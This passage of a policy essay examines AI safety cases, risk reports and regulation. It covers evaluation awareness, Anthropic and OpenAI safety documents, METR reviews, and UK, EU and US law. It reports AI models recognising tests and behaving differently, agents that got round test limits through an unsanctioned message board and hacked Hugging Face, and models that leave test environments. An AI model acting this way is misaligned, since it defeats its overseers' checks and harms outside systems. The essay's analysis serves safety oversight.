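Also in 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an inability argument about scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that a model that failed their tests of stealth and of knowledge about its own situation almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either.

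That argument looks much harder to make for the models of late 2026. Anthropic had investigators examine transcripts of its behaviour tests using tools for reading a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached the level at which the model treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in what direction, recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

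The share of tests that a model recognises matters a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 43% of tests, it will misbehave in about 3.3% of them, which is not far from the true rate of 5% in ordinary use. If it recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.2%. The developer would see an improvement even though the model's behaviour in ordinary use had not changed.

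Recognizing a test might also make a model look worse than it is, because it may be more likely to attack a target that it takes for a simulation. If a newer model went beyond the exercise less often than Mythos 5 did, but its output more often stated that it was in a test, a safety case would need to establish whether the model was better behaved or just quicker to label a situation a test.

### Hazard analysis through the system's life

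Some of the sharpest criticism of these early AI safety cases came from specialists in conventional safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In the usual AI safety case, they say, the developer starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because testing found nothing wrong. Engineers who argue that an aircraft is safe cite the decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of a crash, as well as its crash-free test flights.

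Feakins and colleagues want developers to start identifying hazards before training and to continue until they retire the model. For example, to reduce the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical weapon, the developer would first ask whether it could remove the relevant science from the training text. The developer probably could not remove it all, because there is too much text. It could then train the model on human ratings of its answers so that the model refuses dangerous requests, and have it reason about safety rules before it answers. Finally, a named person would have to accept the remaining risk, including any new problem the precautions had created, such as a model that flatters its users.

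This is close to how an offshore company ranks its precautions. It also lets reviewers question more than test scores, such as why the developer used a particular training method when a safer one was available.

The criticism is somewhat too broad. Goemans and colleagues included monitoring after release and a plan for revising the case, and some developers have since based arguments on how they trained their models. Analysing a system over its whole life also does not solve the problem of measurement. A developer that removes dangerous text from its training data still has to test the model to find out whether this worked.

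Feakins and colleagues also suggest using the ALARP test, but it is difficult to apply to catastrophes. Suppose a precaution removes a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. It prevents 8,000 expected deaths, a benefit of £16 billion at £2 million per death, before any allowance for disproportion. If the chance were one in a billion, the benefit would be £16 million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for an AI model, so the calculation would justify almost any decision.

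More fundamentally, they argue that the use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation does little to justify AI safety cases that don't use those industries' methods. Supporters' appeal to those industries was never very strong, since Buhl and colleagues themselves acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

### Proposals for better cases

Habli and other researchers at York had already offered an alternative in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which calls for safety cases that are balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case deals with safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and is open about the trade-offs. An integrated case brings the social and technical parts into one argument that a reader can trace. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including close attention to where and how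 people will use the system.

The approach suits a hospital that wants a model to draft consultation notes. The hospital can describe its doctors, its patients and how someone checks each note, so the model's own dangerous capabilities are one part of a larger case. The approach helps the developer less, because the developer releases the same model to thousands of organisations and cannot describe each of them. It still has to make some general claim about what the model can and will do.

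*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to keep safety cases up to date, and demonstrates it on the cyber template. Measurable indicators are attached to the claims in a case, and software alerts the developer when an indicator crosses its limit. In the example of the 50 exercises, the developer might rerun the tests whenever a better way of prompting the model appeared, and reopen the case if non-experts solved more than 12. The Nimrod's safety case lacked this link between indicators and claims. The method would have caught the AISI incident only if somebody had already thought of an indicator for it.

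The AISI researchers and their co-authors on the cyber template also pointed out that it treated each claim as either true or false. They suggested attaching a probability to each claim and working out how much confidence the top claim deserves. Barrett and colleagues tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), using an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found confidence hard to quantify, but the attempt could still improve the case by making its writers look for weak points. To make the estimates easier to repeat, they had a panel of AI models produce them, although similar models may make the same mistake.

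### Would a risk report be more honest?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He thinks that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will harm their reasoning, much as Leveson had said about engineers. He also objects that AI companies have different incentives. An offshore operator that cannot make its case is not allowed to start production, but Greenblatt expects that an AI company without a good case would very likely carry on anyway, while pressing its staff to make the case look as good as possible.

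He would rather have companies publish risk reports. A risk report would collect the important evidence on both sides, including incidents, staff opinions, broken commitments and risks that nobody can rule out, without having to reach a verdict. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review it and check what the company had removed before publication.

Greenblatt gives the best argument against requiring developers only to report evidence of danger. If a developer has to prove safety and fails, the natural conclusion is that it should stop, but if it only has to report evidence of danger and that evidence is scarce, people may conclude that it can continue. The developer can also avoid looking for such evidence. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but he doubts that a weak safety case would make anyone act. He would accept a safety case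 as one part of a risk report, where reviewers could challenge it.

A reader replied that renaming the document would make little difference, since people reluctant to write about extreme dangers in a safety case would be just as reluctant in a risk report. The Ministry of Defence's brief experience with "Risk Cases" somewhat supports that view. But Greenblatt wants to change the document's contents and reviewers as well as its name.

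### What Anthropic has published

By late 2026, no developer had published a safety case covering all the major risks of a frontier model. In September, Cotra wrote that no company's public claims adequately covered even the risk of losing control of AI. The closest documents are Anthropic's risk reports, which the company organises largely as arguments for low risk.

The first, a trial, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it in October 2025 with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

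In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without serious trouble.

METR was more critical of a second argument from the same month, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) said the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

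METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested the model was incapable of such work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. The developer had in effect released the model first and got much of the evidence for its safety afterwards. The offshore equivalent would be to start production and then count the first months without an accident as part of the safety case.

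Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much more elaborate, at 186 pages. Its part on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, contains eight numbered claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment affecting the model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. On each of these grounds alone, it describes such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

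Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the initial probability that a model is misaligned is 20%, and each of the four pieces of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is aligned. Together they reduce the probability to about 0.3%. But if all four could mislead for the same reason, they may be little stronger than one, which would leave the probability at about 8%. Test recognition could be such a reason, because much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models also came from tests. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

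Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. A model can find mistakes in an argument, but its opinion is poor evidence of whether models like it are trustworthy.

The report does contain bad news. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automatic filters for chemical and biological risks. These disclosures are some evidence against Greenblatt's fear, although he might reply that Anthropic had followed his advice by writing a risk report. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company left cyberattacks out of its core threats, so the report has no counterpart to the 2024 template.

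The report covered February to July 2026, and Anthropic published it on 14 August. METR's evaluation of the next model, Mythos 5.1, appeared 18 days later.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), describes the work as relatively lightweight, because the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to go on. Reviewers who see only a report can check whether its conclusions follow from the stated facts, but they can't check the facts themselves, and the Nimrod's safety case failed because its facts were wrong.

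METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including extensive unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which other researchers cannot weigh without seeing the evidence.

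## What law and institutions would AI safety cases need?

METR examines Anthropic's models by agreement with the company, whereas HSE can board an oil platform, read its records and stop it operating without the owner's agreement. Frontier AI has something like a hazard-management framework, one of Hopkins's five features of a safety case regime. The large developers have written safety frameworks, and California has required them to publish these since January 2026. Legal duties, outside examination and worker protections are much less developed.

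### A duty to prevent harm

In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. They think Britain may need it together with four other measures: targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The government doesn't have to accept these proposals.

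A duty to prevent harm, taken literally, would be stricter than any duty Britain imposes on oil companies. If a model has hundreds of millions of users, some will use it to commit fraud, so every large developer would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. Prosecutors would then probably ignore the duty, as happened with the American duty to keep drilling rigs free from recognised hazards.

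Adding the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" would make the duty usable. Suppose two developers screen requests with a filter that blocks most questions about making dangerous viruses, and a third has no filter. A regulator could cite the first two as evidence that a filter is practicable, and the third would have to install one or show that the cost was grossly disproportionate. Parliament would not need to pass a rule about filters. The duty would help less where even the most careful developers don't know which precautions work.

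The MPs also want Britain to define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and say that such decisions must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. HSE has set such a limit for workers, at 1 in 1,000 a year. A limit for AI would be harder to agree on. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

A government would also have to decide which harms belong in a safety case. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes harms such as deepfake sexual images and discriminatory profiling of prisoners. These harms need laws, but a safety case that covered every way AI can hurt someone might obscure the rare catastrophes, a fault Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases. The offshore regulations avoid this problem by limiting the safety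 case to major accidents.

The European Union already imposes a duty of this general kind. Under its AI Act, companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to things like public health and safety. The Act does not require them to keep reducing these risks until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

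### Whether workplace law already applies

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 clearly applies to a hospital or factory that uses AI. It could also apply to a developer such as London-based Google DeepMind, because section 3 protects people who are not its employees, and since the Science Museum case prosecutors have had to prove only a possibility of danger.

A prosecutor who tried this would face difficulties. The Act deals with health and safety, so it would more easily cover a model that helped someone disable a hospital's computers than one that helped someone empty bank accounts. A company that trains its models in Texas would argue that it conducts that part of its business outside Britain. Section 6 also places duties on those who design, import or supply equipment for use at work, but Parliament wrote it with machinery in mind. It is unclear whether a model that customers use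 over the internet counts as equipment.

The American general duty is narrower still, since it protects only a company's own employees. Existing workplace law therefore applies mainly to the organisations that use AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that developers also have far too much freedom to pass liability to these organisations, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. A hospital, for example, can't find out how its supplier trained the model.

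### OpenAI's plan for safety cases before training

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits on a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter in which Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, questioned the AI minister. A safety case written just before a model's release would have come too late to prevent this.

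On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

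*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the procedure in more detail. The team has to explain how it trains the model to behave, confines it, and watches for trouble. It must, for example, look for training tasks that let a model earn a high score by cheating, and keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do. Testers keep attacking the confinement to find weaknesses.

Another member of staff then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, the company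 must be ready to pause every affected run.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. They address several criticisms of earlier safety cases. Squair had wanted authors to argue that their own system was unsafe, and the guidelines give someone that task through the dissent report. An automatic pause is valuable because it doesn't depend on a manager who may be tired or ambitious, but staff could defeat it by acknowledging alerts without investigating them.

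All the reviewers still work for OpenAI. Suppose each of three leaders has an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices it is seven in eight. If all three rely on the same briefing from the training team, that chance may be little better than one in two. A head of research also wants the training run to go ahead, whereas HSE's assessors gain nothing when a platform starts production.

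When OpenAI reviews its own system, its staff know the system better than an outsider would and can stop a run within minutes. An offshore operator has the same advantages over HSE, but it must also convince someone outside the company.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls it could halt the release of a model. The new guidelines give oversight bodies like this access to the safety cases, and give auditors enough access to check them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the agreement covers the kind of decisions OpenAI's employees made before and after the July incident, including how quickly to resume training the same models. The committee is only partly independent of OpenAI, though more so than the training team's managers, and the agreement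 binds no other company.

Two companies can reach opposite conclusions when each judges the safety of its own models. In August OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed. But both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the company that waited risked falling behind. An outside regulator could at least hold both to the same standard.

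### Who can refuse a safety argument?

In Britain, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, no developer needs an outside body to accept its safety argument before training or releasing a frontier model. The authorities there differ in what they can find out and what they can do afterwards.

Britain's AISI has no regulatory powers and can test a model only if the developer cooperates. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that this cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and the company disagree about safety. AISI's funding is comparable to that of earlier regulators. In 2025 it put its budget at £66 million a year, while HSE's planned offshore budget for 1994–95 was £35 million, and prices have roughly doubled since. Britain has the specialists but has not given them a law to enforce, which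 is the opposite of New Zealand's problem before Pike River.

The government has not committed to one. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told MPs that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, went a little further and set out four principles. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies. He described the principles as the start of a conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

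The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a supplier up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code under which a developer gives the Commission a report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and state when that reasoning would no longer hold.

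That is close to a safety case, though the Commission, like HSE at chemical sites, never formally accepts the report. Oversight is weakest before a model's release. According to Reuters, citing Bloomberg, the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can block the sale of a model but not its training.

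American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires notification within 72 hours. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

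OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and European laws, covers models released to outside users. It covers internal use in only some cases, for risks that arise when models evade oversight. California requires developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from internal use, but no state official can reject what they submit.

China comes closer to requiring permission. Since 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The tests mostly check for forbidden political content and other unlawful output. A government can therefore check models before a public launch, but checking for unlawful output is much easier than judging whether a model might escape human control.

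Some British MPs want a new body. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with real enforcement powers. If one body dealt with everything from facial recognition to loss of control, it would need a separate division for catastrophic risk, as Cullen wanted for offshore safety within HSE. Otherwise the far more numerous complaints about everyday harms could take up most of its time.

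### Researchers who disagree with their employer

AI researchers have no equivalent of the elected safety representatives on oil platforms. They have whistleblower protections, but these help only after someone has decided to risk speaking out.

California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts insufficient whistleblower protection among the gaps in Britain.

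On 9 October 2026, eleven days after publishing its training guidelines, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

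Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company that lets evaluators see unreleased models needs confidentiality rules, and employees can break them with good intentions. But whichever account is true, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious, including whoever writes OpenAI's next dissent report. Offshore workers similarly became more cautious when they heard that a colleague was "not required back".

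The dispute also points to a gap in the law. An offshore representative has a legal right to talk to HSE, but California's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include outside evaluators such as METR. A researcher's freedom to speak to one therefore depends largely on company policy. Lawmakers could fix this by naming approved evaluators in the statute or by making the evaluator part of a regulator.

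Some researchers speak up only after they leave. On 13 October former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs that they had left because of safety concerns, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered questions straight afterwards, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). People who resign in protest can tell a regulator what to investigate, though they are not a representative sample of staff.

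Even well-protected AI staff could not fully play the role that workers play offshore. An oil worker who reports a broken fire door may be saving their own life. AI researchers often own shares in their employer, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm are outside the company. A regime for AI would also need some way to represent the public, as the residents' panel does for tall buildings.

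### Skills, money and secrets

AISI shows that a government can hire dozens of people who understand frontier models. Keeping them is harder because the companies they examine pay far more, and the work changes so fast that their knowledge soon goes out of date. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Britain would have to retain and constantly refresh these skills.

Movement between government and industry can create conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs ARIA, a public research funding agency, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Offshore regulators also hire from the companies they regulate, but there are many oil companies and only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an AI examiner is much more likely to be assessing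 a past or future employer.

Funding is the easier problem, because governments could charge the developers. If 50 specialists each billed 1,600 hours a year at HSE's current offshore rate of £332 an hour, they would bring in about £27 million a year. The largest developers could easily afford that between them. A compulsory levy would also be safer than letting each developer choose and pay its own evaluator, because the evaluator might lose the work after a critical review.

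Confidentiality is a stronger objection for AI than it was for oil. A competitor gains little from a description of how an oil platform protects its refuge, but evidence about how quickly AI speeds up a company's research may help rivals do the same. Anthropic gave this reason for removing evidence from METR's October assessment. Byrne, the MP who chairs the business committee, raised these redactions with the prime minister, Burnham, who replied that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene.

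A regulator could read the complete case and publish a version with the dangerous parts removed, as the American nuclear regulator does with licence applications. The developer would no longer decide alone what the public may see. The regulator would become an attractive target for spies, so its security would have to be as good as the companies'. It would also need safe ways to test models, since Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people during an exercise AISI was running with the safeguards off.

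Burnham's idea of placing experts inside the companies would reduce the need to transfer secrets. Embedded inspectors see more than visiting ones, but they also become friendly with the staff they inspect. The American nuclear regulator, which has long stationed inspectors at power plants, rotates them for that reason.

### Foreign and openly released models

A company cannot operate an oil platform in British waters without obeying British law. But companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading AI models, which people in Britain use over the internet. Britain could forbid these companies to sell a model in Britain without an accepted safety case, but it could not forbid them to train the model, nor could it protect itself from a criminal using the model abroad. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test, so a ban on sales would not have applied.

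Britain also has less leverage over developers because its market is small. A developer that found the British process slow could release its model everywhere else and wait for British businesses to complain. The EU is a larger market, and its AI Act covers anyone who supplies a model there, wherever the company is based. Britain could accept the findings of another country's regulator, as countries do with airliners, but only once another country has a regulator whose findings are reliable enough. The MPs want an international convention on AI safety in 2027, during Britain's G20 presidency.

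Safety cases are even harder to enforce for openly released models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and train the model further. Suspending an oil platform's safety case stops the platform from operating, but suspending a published model's safety case would not stop the copies people had already downloaded. The MPs list weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap, and note that Chinese developers are producing more of these models.

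A safety case for open release would therefore have to be convincing before publication and cover anything a skilled user might do to the model. In practice, the developer would need an inability argument, which is becoming harder to make for the strongest models. A regulator could ask the developer to offer the model through its own servers for several months first. That would produce useful evidence about ordinary misuse, but little about what people could do after altering the weights.

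A foreign developer might ignore the request. The law could then place duties on those who bring the model into Britain, such as a company that builds it into a medical product. Section 6 of the 1974 Act places similar duties on importers of machinery. This would protect the product's users but would not stop someone from downloading the model to attack a hospital. Other defences, such as faster software repairs, would have to deal with that threat.

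### Other ways to regulate

Fixed standards are better than safety cases for some precautions. A government could require tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, or require training to stop when staff leave a serious alert unanswered. Like the shutdown valves that Britain required offshore in 1989, these precautions would make sense for the whole industry. Fixed tests of a model's abilities would become outdated much faster. Regulators applying a 2024 rule based on a set of hacking exercises would now learn little about an agent that can attack a network by itself.

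Licensing could help regulators keep up with rapidly changing models. A regulator that had to accept a separate case for each new model would soon fall behind, as Britain's building regulator did. It could instead license a developer for several years, based on how the developer trains, contains and tests its models, and require a new case only when a model or method fell outside the agreed limits. Victoria's chemical plants and Britain's main-line railways are regulated roughly like this. A long-standing worry is that licensing shifts responsibility to the licensing body. A slow or costly process would also favour companies that are already large.

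Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause and lets them choose how to prevent it. It needs no inspectors. It works tolerably well for frequent, moderate harms with identifiable victims, but it fails for catastrophes. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so liability would give the company too little reason to prevent such damage. Courts would also struggle to decide how much of the harm from an attack to attribute to the model and how much to the person using it.

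An auditor can check facts, such as whether a filter was running, and might have spotted the eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework can pass a company whose framework is poor. Occidental also had audits but did not act on their findings. Illinois's audits will be more useful if someone has the power to make the company respond.

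In *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for management-based regulation, in which the law requires companies to study the risks of their own systems and plan how to control them. They think AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers. They compare this kind of regulation to a dog leash, which lets the dog explore but protects other people only while someone holds it firmly.

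Safety case regimes are a demanding form of this approach, because the company must also convince a regulator. Some evidence suggests that the less demanding form can work. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that American factories reduced their toxic releases more in states that required them to write pollution prevention plans than in other states. But factories measure their releases every year, so managers and officials can see whether a plan is working. An AI developer with a poor plan for preventing a catastrophe might see no sign of trouble until the catastrophe happened, which is the strongest reason to have an outsider examine the plan first.
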